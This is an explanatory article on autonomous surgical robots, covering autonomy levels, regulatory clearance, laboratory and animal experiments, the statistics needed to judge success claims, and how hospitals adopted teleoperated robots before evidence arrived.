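# Pressure on surgeons to hand control to autonomous surgical machines as success rates rise

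## What surgical machines do on their own, and what the surgeon still does

An autonomous surgical machine is a robot that chooses and carries out surgical movements itself, for one step of an operation or for all of it. A few such machines already cut bone or remove prostate tissue in patients while a surgeon watches, and engineers are working on machines that would do far more. As a machine's results improve, it becomes harder to justify having a surgeon operate instead, since the patient would get the worse operation. But the more operations machines perform, the less practice surgeons get for taking over when a machine fails.

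### Teleoperated and autonomous robots

In most operations that hospitals describe as robotic, surgeons do not yet face this pressure, because the robot does nothing by itself. It is teleoperated, meaning that a surgeon at a console directs its every movement. The best-known example is the da Vinci system, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon moves hand controls, and the instruments inside the patient repeat the movement. Gültekin, Karabük and Köse (2021), in *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, object to calling such a machine a robot, since it only repeats motion. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which controls the sale of medical devices, cleared da Vinci in 2000 as the equivalent of non-robotic equipment for laparoscopy, or keyhole surgery.

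*The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues, 2025) cites roughly 6,000 da Vinci machines and about 8.5 million procedures. Surgeons controlled the machines in those procedures, so the record is not evidence of how well a machine would operate without them. Machines that choose their own movements in soft tissue are still experimental. One example is the Johns Hopkins University robot that completed part of a gallbladder operation on a pig cadaver, described in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025).

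News reports often blur the difference between what the machine does and what the surgeon does. They did so in July 2026, when a team at the University of California San Diego published two gallbladder removals in live pigs (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*). The robot holding the instruments was a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid not designed for surgery. One senior surgeon drove it from a console in both operations, using a hand controller, a foot pedal and a headset that showed the view from inside the animal. The software converted each movement of the surgeon's hand into the position the robot's wrist had to take and kept each instrument pivoting around the point where it entered the body, but it did not choose where to cut.

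People also did much of the work at the bedside. Surgeons placed the ports, and a human assistant held the camera and the tissue for most of both operations. The team closed the gallbladder's duct and artery by conventional laparoscopy because no clip applier fitted the robot. They also set up, recalibrated or repositioned the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second.

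UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* correctly calls the robots teleoperated but describes the second operation as the work of two robots side by side. Liang and colleagues report only that a second humanoid briefly held the camera and tissue during the first operation. Some journalists left out the surgeon at the console altogether. Yu (2026), in *'Surgie' the humanoid robot makes history with world-first live animal surgeries*, describes one operation as "led by a humanoid robot and assisted by a surgeon", which reverses the roles. Geo News' *Humanoid robots perform historic live surgery for first time ever* (2026) reports that the robots clipped vessels themselves under "strict human supervision", but the surgeon was controlling the robots, and they placed no clips. Other accounts, including the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate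 in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026), make clear that the robots were teleoperated. Outlook Business' *Who Is 'Surgie'?* does too, and corrects descriptions of the robot as AI-powered, but it repeats the university's version of the second operation. An autonomous surgical assistant is one of the San Diego team's future goals.

### The levels of autonomy

Engineers and surgeons grade these machines from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy), according to which decisions the machine makes. Yang and colleagues proposed the six levels for medical robots in 2017, and Lee, Baker and colleagues adapted them to surgery in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024). The table uses the adapted definitions. Its examples for levels 4 and 5 are hypothetical, and the level 4 example comes from *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024).

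| Level | What the machine does | What the surgeon does | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing; there is no robot | Plans and performs everything | Gallbladder removal with hand-held instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | Steadies, guides or limits the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement continuously | Keyhole surgery with da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed task | Supplies the plan, starts the task, watches | Removal of prostate tissue with the AquaBeam waterjet |
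| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for the individual patient and carries out the approved one | Selects or revises the plan, watches | Bone milling for a knee or hip implant with TSolution One |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Selects the best plan, carries it out, makes small changes on the way, and can finish without help | Approves the plan, supervises, may step in | Tumour removal that adapts to live images to spare healthy tissue |
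| 5, full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole procedure and copes with complications | Nothing that the machine needs | Gallbladder removal with no surgeon involved |

The surgeon lets go of the instrument in the step from level 1 to level 2. Dentists can buy both kinds of robot for implant surgery. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* explains that with a level 1 robot, the clinician holds the handpiece while the arm steadies it and keeps it on course. A level 2 robot drills the planned hole itself under continuous supervision. At level 3, the machine also drafts the plan. At level 4, the surgeon is in principle no longer needed after approving the plan.

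Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's databases up to December 2023 and found 49 surgical robots. They rated 42 at level 1 autonomy, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* reports that no surgical robot has yet reached level 5.

These counts depend heavily on who grades the machines. Lee and colleagues put da Vinci at level 1. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues put it at level 0 in their text, but list a da Vinci operation on tongue tumours at level 2. Lee and colleagues put AquaBeam at level 2, while Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) put it at level 3 in *At the cutting edge*. Bone-milling robots are at level 3 in Lee's review, but Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) put them at level 4 in *Surgery 4.0*, along with the lasers that eye surgeons use to correct sight.

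The papers disagree because they use different criteria. Lee and colleagues look mainly at who draws up the plan, and they keep AquaBeam at level 2 because the surgeon does. Khanna and colleagues give level 3 to any machine that carries out a patient's plan without direct control in real time. Gumbs and colleagues look at whether the machine, rather than a human hand, alters the tissue, even if it follows a fixed program. Following a fixed program seems insufficient for level 4 as Lee and colleagues define it, because a level 4 machine has to adjust its plan during the operation. A hospital told by a manufacturer that a machine is "level 3" or "level 4" therefore still has to find out who makes the plan, who approves it, and what the machine does when the anatomy differs from the scan. Lee and colleagues also warn that the level doesn't fully measure risk, which depends on the procedure.

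### Machines that already perform a step on patients

Bone milling is the longest established of these steps. Surgeons used a robot called ROBODOC to prepare a thigh bone for a hip replacement in 1992. A team in Busan, South Korea, performed the first total knee replacement with TSolution One in 2012, and the FDA first cleared that system in 2015. Planning software prepares a procedure for the patient's anatomy, which the surgeon checks and approves. The surgeon then registers the anatomy, matching the bone on the table to the bone in the plan. The robot mills the cavity for the implant while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. This supervision matters because, as Rivero-Moreno and colleagues point out, the robot cannot tell one type of tissue from another and only makes its scheduled cuts.

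AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a robotic waterjet, without heat. The surgeon uses a scope and ultrasound to view the prostate and mark out its cross-section, the angle and depth of the jet, and the contours of the tissue to remove. The machine cannot work outside those limits, and Khanna and colleagues state that a surgeon always supervises it. The FDA allowed it on the market in 2017.

Laser eye surgery works in much the same way. The surgeon sets the parameters, docks the eye to the machine, and supervises as one laser cuts a flap in the cornea and another removes tissue beneath it in a programmed sequence. Gumbs and colleagues treat this as accepted clinical practice. Lee's review does not list these lasers among its level 2 and level 3 machines, so it gives no FDA clearance date for them. It does list two less familiar level 3 machines, both first cleared in 2011: ARTAS, which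 harvests hair follicles for transplants, and Mona Lisa, which proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide.

The FDA did not require the makers of TSolution One, ARTAS, Mona Lisa or AquaBeam to show that their machines operate better than a surgeon. The first three took the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AquaBeam had no equivalent, so it took the De Novo route, in which the FDA classifies a new kind of device by its risk. The agency regulates all of these robots as moderate-risk devices. Only 19 of the 49 robots in Lee's review had data from clinical testing, although all three level 3 machines did. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", which implies that the surgeon controls the instruments directly and continuously. That is hardly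 true of a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues expect that level 4 and level 5 machines might have to pass premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review.

These machines also do work that is easy by surgical standards. Bone keeps its shape, so a plan made from a scan still fits during the operation, whereas bowel and blood vessels stretch, bleed and move with each breath. Khanna and colleagues observe that autonomy in clinical use is mostly limited to hard tissue and to procedures with simpler manipulation, and that in soft tissue, prototypes have reached only basic skills such as suturing. A good record in milling knees is therefore weak evidence of how well a machine would operate on an inflamed gallbladder.

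### Which decision passes to the machine

Handing over control means letting the machine perform a step or a whole operation the surgeon would otherwise perform. It can cover three separate decisions: whether to operate, how to operate, and how to make each movement.

The machines now in use mainly take over the surgeon's movements. With AquaBeam, the surgeon decides that the patient needs the procedure and draws the contours, and the machine moves the jet. TSolution One also takes over part of the decision about how to operate, since its software drafts the plan, but the surgeon can still reject the draft. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) explains that an international technical report on medical equipment makes a finer distinction between generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. Generating and selecting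 are part of deciding how to operate, and executing covers the movements. The supervising surgeon monitors the machine and can stop it or take over, though the machine may also monitor itself.

The levels of autonomy deal with planning and performing an operation, and hardly cover the decision whether to operate. Software is starting to inform that decision too. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues describe a study of about 1.48 million surgical patients at 20 hospitals in the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center network, in which a machine-learning model used health records to identify those at high risk of death or of serious heart or brain complications after surgery. It predicted deaths better than the standard risk calculator. Such a model moves no instruments, but a surgeon who relies on it to turn patients away lets it influence a larger decision than any the milling robot makes. Implanted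 defibrillators go further in that they detect and treat a dangerous heart rhythm with no clinician involved. Gumbs and colleagues consider them level 5 "in all but name", but a doctor first decides that the patient should have the device.

A surgeon can hand over the movements and still decide which operation to perform and on which patient. If a machine moves more steadily than a surgeon, that is a reason to let it cut, but not a reason to let it make those decisions.

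### Legal terms

Handing any of these decisions to a machine has legal consequences. The standard of care is the conduct the law requires of a reasonably competent practitioner in the circumstances. A surgeon who falls below it, for instance by approving a milling plan without looking at it, may be negligent.

Informed consent is a patient's agreement to treatment after a clinician has explained its material risks and the reasonable alternatives. If the treatment is surgery by an autonomous machine, the alternatives may include the same operation performed by a surgeon.

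Product liability is a manufacturer's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product. It could apply if a robot with faulty software milled outside the plan the surgeon had approved. The surgeon might still have to explain why he or she did not stop the robot.

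## How to judge a claim that the machine outperforms the surgeon

Claims that a machine outperforms surgeons on soft tissue rest mainly on measurements of stitches and cut surfaces, which engineers took on artificial organs, animal organs outside the body and a few live animals. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* says that early bowel-suturing experiments changed the clinical question from whether autonomy is useful to where it is safe. That claim goes beyond what the experiments showed. Evenly spaced stitches are a good sign, but a hospital cannot use them to predict how many patients would bleed, leak or die.

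### The experiments so far

The best-known robot for sewing two ends of bowel together is STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot. In *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery*, Shademan and colleagues (2016) tested it under supervision on pig bowel outside the body and in living pigs. They concluded that its results were better than those of expert surgeons and of teleoperated robots. However, STAR and the surgeons did not differ significantly in how often they misplaced the needle, according to Medical Xpress's *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue surgery'* (2016).

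*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) compared a later, keyhole version of STAR with surgeons using hand-held keyhole instruments and surgeons using a teleoperated robot. The team measured the spacing of the stitches, how much tissue each stitch caught, how often the needle needed correcting, the time taken, whether the bowel stayed open, and the pressure at which the join leaked. On bowel outside the body, STAR was more accurate and consistent than the expert surgeons. The team also reported good joins in living pigs, four of them according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. In live animals, STAR placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, so about one in three needed another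 try.

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins gallbladder robot, learned by imitating surgeons. One model uses the camera image to produce an instruction in words, and a second model turns the instruction into movements. The first can also issue a correction when the second makes an error. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the robot on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. The organs came from dead pigs, so they did not bleed. The robot completed its part of the operation, clipping and cutting the duct and artery, on all eight. That part involved 17 tasks, and the robot took longer over it than a surgeon would, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. Axel Krieger, one of the robot's developers, told Science Friday that nobody had to intervene. People did give the robot routine help, which the team did not count as intervention.

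In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) gave a robot the harder task of cutting a tumour out of a kidney together with a thin layer of healthy tissue around it. A surgeon who cuts into the tumour by mistake often finds out only when the pathologist reports, hours or days later. The robot operated on phantoms, artificial organs that the team cast in hydrogel from four patients' scans. Before each cut, it took a new depth image, estimated where the hidden tumour lay and proposed where to cut next. It removed eight tumours, all with clear margins, meaning that no tumour reached the cut surface. When the team allowed it only one image, taken at the start, it failed in all four attempts.

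A supervisor had to approve every cutting plan in these procedures and had the robot replan 20 times, eight of them in one procedure. The suction gripper lost its hold three times, and someone reattached it by hand.

One surgeon removed four such tumours for comparison, also with clear margins. The surgeon averaged 3 minutes 46 seconds against the robot's 12 minutes, and removed less than half as much healthy kidney. The robot's closest cut averaged 2.2 mm from the tumour, compared with 0.6 mm for the surgeon. Part of this difference arose because the robot was instructed to aim for a 6 mm margin, while the surgeon was free to choose the margin. Kilmer and colleagues consider the samples too small for a statistical comparison.

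Some teams have moved on to live animals. The Chinese University of Hong Kong trained software in simulation and used it in a live animal for three assisting tasks: holding tissue back, picking up gauze and placing a clip. MicroPort, a Chinese manufacturer, reports that its Toumai robot autonomously carried out 88% of the steps of an operation on a live pig in December 2025. The company's own figure doesn't show which steps the surgeon performed, and those could have been the dangerous ones.

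*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer account of who did what in an experiment on rabbits. The team fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and trained software on 849 recorded attempts at removing the appendix from four live rabbits. The software then controlled two robot arms in four other rabbits, cutting with an electric current, and completed the operation in three. Each time, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key at the start of each phase of the operation. The key was necessary because the software's own estimate of the phase agreed with the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. The software controlled the arms for 15 to 34 seconds per animal. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it reached the tissue, and the team finished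 by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up. The team did not compare the robot with a surgeon and does not claim full autonomy.

The poorest results come from *SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a robot could complete a stitch, from picking up the needle to tying the knot. The team trained four models on 1,890 demonstrations and ran them on a research version of the da Vinci robot, using a practice pad. A person marked where the needle should go in and come out. The best model finished 3 stitches out of 10 without help. It finished none out of 10 when the team changed the wound, and none when they changed the lighting or the instruments. Haworth and colleagues describe this as "performance well below that of expert surgeons", although they did not test any surgeons. They also consider SRT-H's gallbladder tasks less dexterous than suturing,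 and several of them helped to build SRT-H.

None of these teams reports operating on a patient. Machines such as AquaBeam do remove soft tissue from patients, and Kilmer and colleagues date autonomous surgery to PROBOT, a prostate robot from 1991. But these machines do not sew or dissect, and *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* still ranks STAR's work in pigs as the most advanced preclinical example.

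### What counted as a success

A success rate for steps can make a machine look much better than a success rate for operations. SutureBot's best model picked up the needle in 9 attempts out of 10, drove it through the wound in 8, pulled it free in 4 and tied the knot in 9. After a failed step, the team reset the equipment by hand so the model could attempt the next one. In a patient, every step has to work in turn. Multiplying the four rates gives about 26%, which is close to the 3 stitches out of 10 that the model completed. Even a machine that performs each step correctly 95% of the time would get through a 20-step operation without an error only 36% of the time.

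The measured result may also differ from the outcome the patient cares about. The pressure at which a fresh join in the bowel gives way is only a guide to whether it will leak a week later, and a clear margin in hydrogel is only a guide to whether a cancer will return. Nagy and Haidegger point out in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* that engineers have not agreed on how to measure autonomous surgery. The measures that trainers use for surgeons do not solve this, because a smooth, short instrument path may indicate skill in a person without indicating that a machine has done the job well.

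A manufacturer that quotes only how closely its software predicts a surgeon's recorded movements could be recommending its most dangerous version. Yee and colleagues compared 31 versions of their software in simulation. They could score each version on its predictions, which is quick and needs no robot, or let it operate on a simulated rabbit. As they retrained more layers of the image-processing network, the predictions got slightly better, but the share of runs in which the robot strained dangerously against the entry port rose from 6% to 69%.

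The hardest part of defining success is deciding how to count human help. Kilmer and colleagues count eight successes in eight because all eight tumours came out with clear margins. If needing a new plan or a rescue by hand counts as a failure, the same experiment gives two successes in eight. Neither figure is the robot's success rate without a supervisor, because some of the plans the supervisor rejected might have worked and others might have sent the cutter into the tumour. When a surgeon supervises and can override the machine, the results reflect the performance of both, and the surgeon's interventions may have made them better or worse.

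Yee and colleagues blame the failed rabbit operation on the arm's controller rather than on the trained software. That distinction helps an engineer looking for the fault, but a hospital buys the controller along with the software. It should therefore count the operation as a failure, as the paper does when it reports three successes in four operations.

### Which patients and which surgeons

Nagy and Haidegger warn that death rates are a poor measure of a surgeon's skill, because experts accept high-risk patients whom beginners turn away. The same problem would arise with machines, because hospitals would probably start them on straightforward cases, which would make their results look better.

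A machine can look three times as safe as a surgeon only because it receives easier cases. In an invented example, hospitals report a serious-complication rate of 3% when a surgeon operates and 1% when the machine operates unsupervised. This rate is the share of patients who suffer a defined serious harm from the operation. Easy cases go wrong 1% of the time and difficult ones 9% of the time, whoever operates. The machine receives only easy cases, so its rate is 1%. A quarter of the surgeon's cases are difficult, so the surgeon's rate is 3%.

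Assigning patients to the surgeon or the machine at random would remove this bias, provided that each patient is counted in the group they were assigned to. If the machine stops halfway and a surgeon finishes, any complication still counts in the machine's group. Otherwise the machine's worst cases would end up in the surgeon's record. The trial's organisers also have to report which patients they excluded before random assignment. Kilmer and colleagues used phantoms that cannot bleed, with tumours that partly stick out from the kidney, so their result does not cover a tumour deep in the kidney or a cut artery.

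The surgeon and technique chosen for comparison also matter. The kidney robot was compared with only one surgeon, a board-certified urologist who operated four times. STAR was compared with expert surgeons, but a critic quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* said that surgeons often join bowel with staplers, which "can do the whole thing in seconds". STAR's developers replied that they chose the task only to prove that a robot could handle soft tissue. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the machine should compare it with the methods its surgeons actually use, including staplers.

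A hospital should also ask who ran the tests. Krieger is an author of the 2022 STAR paper, the SRT-H paper, the SutureBot paper and the kidney paper. His group also publishes unfavourable results, as it did in the SutureBot paper. But because the four papers share an author, they are not independent confirmations that autonomous surgery works. A hospital would have more reason to trust a machine's results if a team that had no part in building it had repeated them.

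### How many operations it takes

SRT-H succeeded in all eight attempts, a success rate of 100%, but a less reliable robot could have done the same by luck. A robot that fails in one operation out of ten will still complete eight in a row 43% of the time. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well.

If the true success rate is p, and one operation does not affect the next, the chance of eight successes in a row is p⁸. The usual two-sided 95% interval leaves out any rate so low that a result this good would have had less than a 2.5% chance. Setting p⁸ equal to 0.025 gives p = 0.63. Eight out of eight is therefore compatible with a robot that fails in more than a third of its operations. The same method gives these ranges for the other small experiments:

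| Test | Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SRT-H, gallbladders outside the body | 8 of 8 | 63–100% |
| Kidney robot, hydrogel phantoms | 8 of 8 | 63–100% |
| Surgeon, hydrogel phantoms | 4 of 4 | 40–100% |
| Appendix robot, live rabbits | 3 of 4 | 19–99% |
| SutureBot's best model, familiar wound | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| SutureBot's best model, different instruments | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |

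These ranges account only for chance variation among operations of the same kind under the same conditions. They do not account for differences between operating on a hydrogel kidney and a living one.

Counting cuts instead of procedures does not solve the problem. The kidney robot made 77 cuts, all successful, which gives a lower bound of 95% on the success rate per cut. But each tumour took about ten cuts, and one bad cut would have spoiled the result. A robot that succeeds in 95% of its cuts would complete only about 63% of its procedures, the same lower bound that eight successes in eight procedures had already given. The evidence is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest, because later cuts depend on earlier ones, as Kilmer and colleagues acknowledge, and because the eight phantoms were copies of only four kidneys.

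Serious harm is rarer than technical failure, so it takes far more operations to measure. Kilmer and colleagues cite figures showing that, in patients, surgeons leave tumour at the margin in about 5.5% of partial nephrectomies. A robot would need 53 consecutive operations with clear margins to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. As a rule of thumb, after n operations without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3 divided by n. Showing a failure rate below 0.3% therefore takes about 1,000 consecutive cases without a failure (998, from solving 0.997ⁿ = 0.05), or about 1,600 cases if there is one failure. These figures allow a 5% chance of error in one direction. The stricter 2.5% behind the table would raise the 1,000 to about 1,230.

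Small trials can miss rare disasters. If a machine cuts a major artery once in every 1,000 operations, a trial of 300 operations has a 74% chance of recording no such injury. The hospital would then see a clean record and not learn how the machine responds to such an injury.

Comparing two groups takes even more patients. In the invented operation, a randomised trial would need about 770 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3% and 1%, which is feasible for a common operation. Hospitals using identical machines can pool their results, which gives machines an advantage because no two surgeons operate in quite the same way. The advantage lasts only while the software stays the same. If the manufacturer replaces the model after 700 operations, someone has to show that the old results still apply to the new one.

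### Better on average, worse for some patients

Suppose that a large, fair trial confirms the figures for the invented operation: serious complications in 3% of patients with the surgeon and 1% with the unsupervised machine. The machine is then better on average, but it could still be worse for some kinds of patient. Imagine that one patient in ten has scar tissue from earlier surgery, and that 1,000 patients have the operation each way:

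| Patients | Serious complications with the surgeon | Serious complications with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 900 without scarring | 24 (2.7%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 100 with scarring | 6 (6%) | 9 (9%) |
| All 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 10 (1%) |

A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would give every patient to the machine and have 10 serious complications. If it sent the scarred patients to the surgeon and the rest to the machine, it would have 7.

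The numbers are invented, but laboratory machines do fail unevenly like this. SutureBot's best model picked up the needle in 9 attempts out of 10 with the instruments it had trained on, and in 1 out of 10 with different ones. The kidney robot lost its grip three times, all on one patient's tumour, whose tip was too small for the suction pad to seal. Kilmer and colleagues also note that the robot's model of the kidney cannot account for anything they did not anticipate in their simulation. Surgeons also have trouble with unusual anatomy, but not necessarily the same kinds that make a machine fail.

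A trial large enough to compare average results will usually be too small to show which kinds of patient are exceptions. For the same 80% chance of detecting a difference between 6% and 9%, a trial would need about 1,200 scarred patients in each group. If one patient in ten is scarred, that means about 12,000 patients in each group, compared with 770 for the overall result. Searching a smaller trial for exceptions can also turn up false ones. Anyone who checks 20 kinds of patient should expect about one to show a "significant" difference by chance, even if the machine is equally good for all of them. A surgeon who thinks a patient is an exception needs a reason that predates the search, such as knowing that the machine's training data included no scarred tissue.

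The surgeons' 3% is also an average of good and bad surgeons. Some may do better than the machine but will find it hard to prove. A surgeon with no serious complications in the last 100 operations has shown only that his or her rate is probably below 3%, which would not distinguish an outstanding surgeon from one slightly better than average.

Even among similar patients, average complication rates do not show who would be better or worse off with the machine. Suppose that, in the same 1,000 patients, the surgeon would cause 30 complications (3%) and the machine 10 (1%). If the machine's 10 complications all occur in patients whom the surgeon would also have harmed, the machine spares 20 people and injures nobody new. If they all occur in patients who would have been fine with the surgeon, the machine spares 30 people and injures 10 others. A trial cannot distinguish between these cases because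 each patient has the operation only once.

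## Where the pressure to hand over control comes from

Hospitals adopted teleoperated surgical robots without waiting for proof that patients did better with them. The robots spread through American surgery in the 2000s and 2010s, and most of the large studies of their results came later. Because surgeons kept control of those robots, this history is a better guide to how hospitals, manufacturers and patients behave when a new machine arrives than to how surgeons would react to losing control.

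### How teleoperated robots spread

Sheetz, Claflin and Dimick (2020), in *Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures*, followed 169,404 patients at 73 Michigan hospitals from January 2012 to June 2018. Trained staff identified the method of each operation from the surgeon's report, which is more reliable than billing codes. The robotic share of operations rose from 1.8% to 15.1%. In groin hernia repair, which the paper cites as an example of an operation where a robot has little theoretical benefit, the share rose from 0.7% to 28.8%.

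Twenty-three of the hospitals began robotic general surgery during the study. Robotic operations made up 3.1% of their total in the first year and 13.1% in the fourth. Before the robot arrived, the share of conventional laparoscopic (keyhole) operations had been growing by 1.3 percentage points a year. Afterwards it shrank by 0.3 points a year. The robot was therefore replacing laparoscopic surgery, which most surgeons already considered safe, as well as open surgery. Sheetz and colleagues do not claim to know what the hospitals would have done without a robot.

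*Procedure-specific outcomes of robotic versus laparoscopic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass and biliopancreatic diversion* reports that the robotic share of gastric bypasses rose from 8.6% in 2015 to 44.0% in 2024.

Robotic kidney removal cost hospitals more than conventional laparoscopic surgery and had about the same rate of major complications. Healio's *Robotic-assisted surgery shows limited benefit for various cancers* (2017) describes a study in which Jeong, Chung and colleagues compared 5,180 patients who had the robotic operation with 18,573 who had the laparoscopic one. The data came from 416 US hospitals between 2003 and 2015, when the robot's share of kidney removals rose from 1.5% to 27.0%. After the team weighted the two groups to make them comparable, the rate of major complications was 3.5% with the robot and 3.8% without. The robotic operation took more than four hours in 46.3% of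 cases, compared with 25.8% for the laparoscopic one, and cost the hospital about $2,700 more per patient.

Later research is more favorable to the robot. *Comparison of Mortality and Morbidity of Robotic Versus Laparoscopic Radical Nephrectomy* found fewer wound infections, shorter stays and fewer switches to open surgery with the robot, although major complications still did not differ. Chung himself, quoted in Robohub's *Brain surgery* (2017), called the robot's help "invaluable" for removing the prostate or part of a kidney, which require a lot of fine cutting and stitching. But *Comparative outcomes and costs of robotic assisted, laparoscopic, and open partial nephrectomy* found that both keyhole methods, robotic and conventional, roughly halved the odds of complications compared with open surgery, so most of that benefit was available without a robot.

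The evidence on gallbladder removal is more worrying. In *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Kalata, Thumma and colleagues (2023) examined the claims of 1,026,088 patients insured by Medicare, the US public programme that mainly covers older people. Between 2010 and 2019, the share of gallbladder removals done with a robot rose from 0.1% to 5.2%. The team counted injuries to the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel, that needed surgical repair within a year. After they adjusted for age, illness and other recorded differences, the rate was 0.7% with the robot and 0.2% with conventional laparoscopy, or about one extra injury in every 200 operations.

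Surgeons might have chosen the robot for their harder cases, which would make it look worse than it was. Kalata and colleagues accounted for this by comparing regions that took up the robot at different speeds. A patient in a fast region was more likely to have a robotic operation, whatever the state of their gallbladder. This comparison gave injury rates of 0.4% with the robot and 0.2% without it, or one extra injury in every 500 operations. It could still mislead if the fast regions differed in some other way that affects injuries, such as their surgeons' experience.

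Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, tested the same objection by sorting Medicare patients into three groups by risk. In every group, the injury rate was about three times as high with the robot as with conventional laparoscopy. Low-risk patients who had the robot were injured more often (0.47%) than high-risk patients who had conventional laparoscopy (0.33%). They suggest one possible reason: surgeons use gallbladder removal as a training case to earn permission to use the robot. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* estimates that a surgeon needs 300 to 450 robotic gallbladder removals to match the injury rate of conventional laparoscopy. In its Medicare data, 87% of the surgeons had performed fewer than ten.

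In each of these operations, surgeons adopted the robot before the evidence on it arrived, and unfavourable evidence did not reverse the trend. *Comparative analysis of Robotic-Assisted, Laparoscopic, and open radical nephrectomy* found that the robot's share of kidney removals rose from 21.8% in 2016 to 29.6% in 2019, although Jeong's team had published its unfavourable results in 2017. An autonomous machine might not need hundreds of operations to learn from, since its software arrives trained, but surgeons would still be new to supervising it.

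### How the pressure reaches the surgeon

For teleoperated robots, some of the pressure on surgeons is on record. For autonomous machines, nearly all of it is still a prediction.

| Source of pressure | How it would reach the surgeon | Documented or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Published outcome comparisons | Patients and managers ask why the surgeon's complication rate is higher than the machine's | Predicted |
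| Hospital purchasing | Managers want an expensive machine in regular use | Rapid use after purchase documented for teleoperated robots |
| Credentialing | The hospital makes experience with the machine a condition of a job or of permission to operate | Training for robotic credentials documented; a requirement to use autonomous machines predicted |
| Insurers and payment rules | The insurer pays less for the operation if a surgeon performs it | Predicted |
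| Patient demand | Patients ask for the machine or go to a hospital that has one | Researchers report it for teleoperated robots; doubtful for autonomous ones |
| Manufacturers' marketing | Advertising and company research persuade hospitals and patients | Documented for teleoperated robots |
| Professional guidelines | A surgical society recommends the machine for certain operations | Predicted |
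| Shortage of surgeons | The hospital has nobody else to perform the operation | Shortage documented; filling it with machines predicted |

Competition between hospitals may matter most. Sheetz and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients were two to five times as likely to have robotic surgery in highly competitive markets as in uncompetitive ones. They also cite evidence that hospitals start advertising a robot as soon as they acquire it, but they did not measure marketing themselves. Jeong told Healio that robots had spread because of company marketing, patients' preference for the latest technology, and recommendations from hospitals and doctors. This is an informed opinion that the kidney study did not test.

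A hospital that owns a machine has a financial reason to use it. If a machine costs $250,000 a year (an invented figure), it adds $2,500 to each operation when used 100 times a year and $500 when used 500 times. A surgeon who prefers to operate by hand therefore makes everyone else's operations look more expensive. Hospitals can also apply pressure when hiring. In the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, Rosen and Edelman (2023) discuss a case in which a surgeon interviewing at a hospital known for its robots has to state how many robotic operations she has performed. They argue that hospitals should build robotic expertise across whole departments instead of recruiting individual surgeons with robotic training.

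Research can serve as marketing. *Comparison of 1-Year Health Care Costs and Use* (Okhawere, Shih and colleagues, 2021) found that patients needed less care in the year after robotic prostate removal than after open surgery, at a similar total cost. Some of its authors worked for Intuitive, the maker of da Vinci. The result may well be right, but a hospital choosing between two keyhole methods needs a different comparison. Enthusiastic reporting can also promote a robot without any company's involvement. Medical Design Briefs introduces an interview with Axel Krieger by crediting his robot with eight complete gallbladder removals and calling it STAR, the name of an older robot. In the interview, Krieger correctly describes eight rounds of clipping and cutting.

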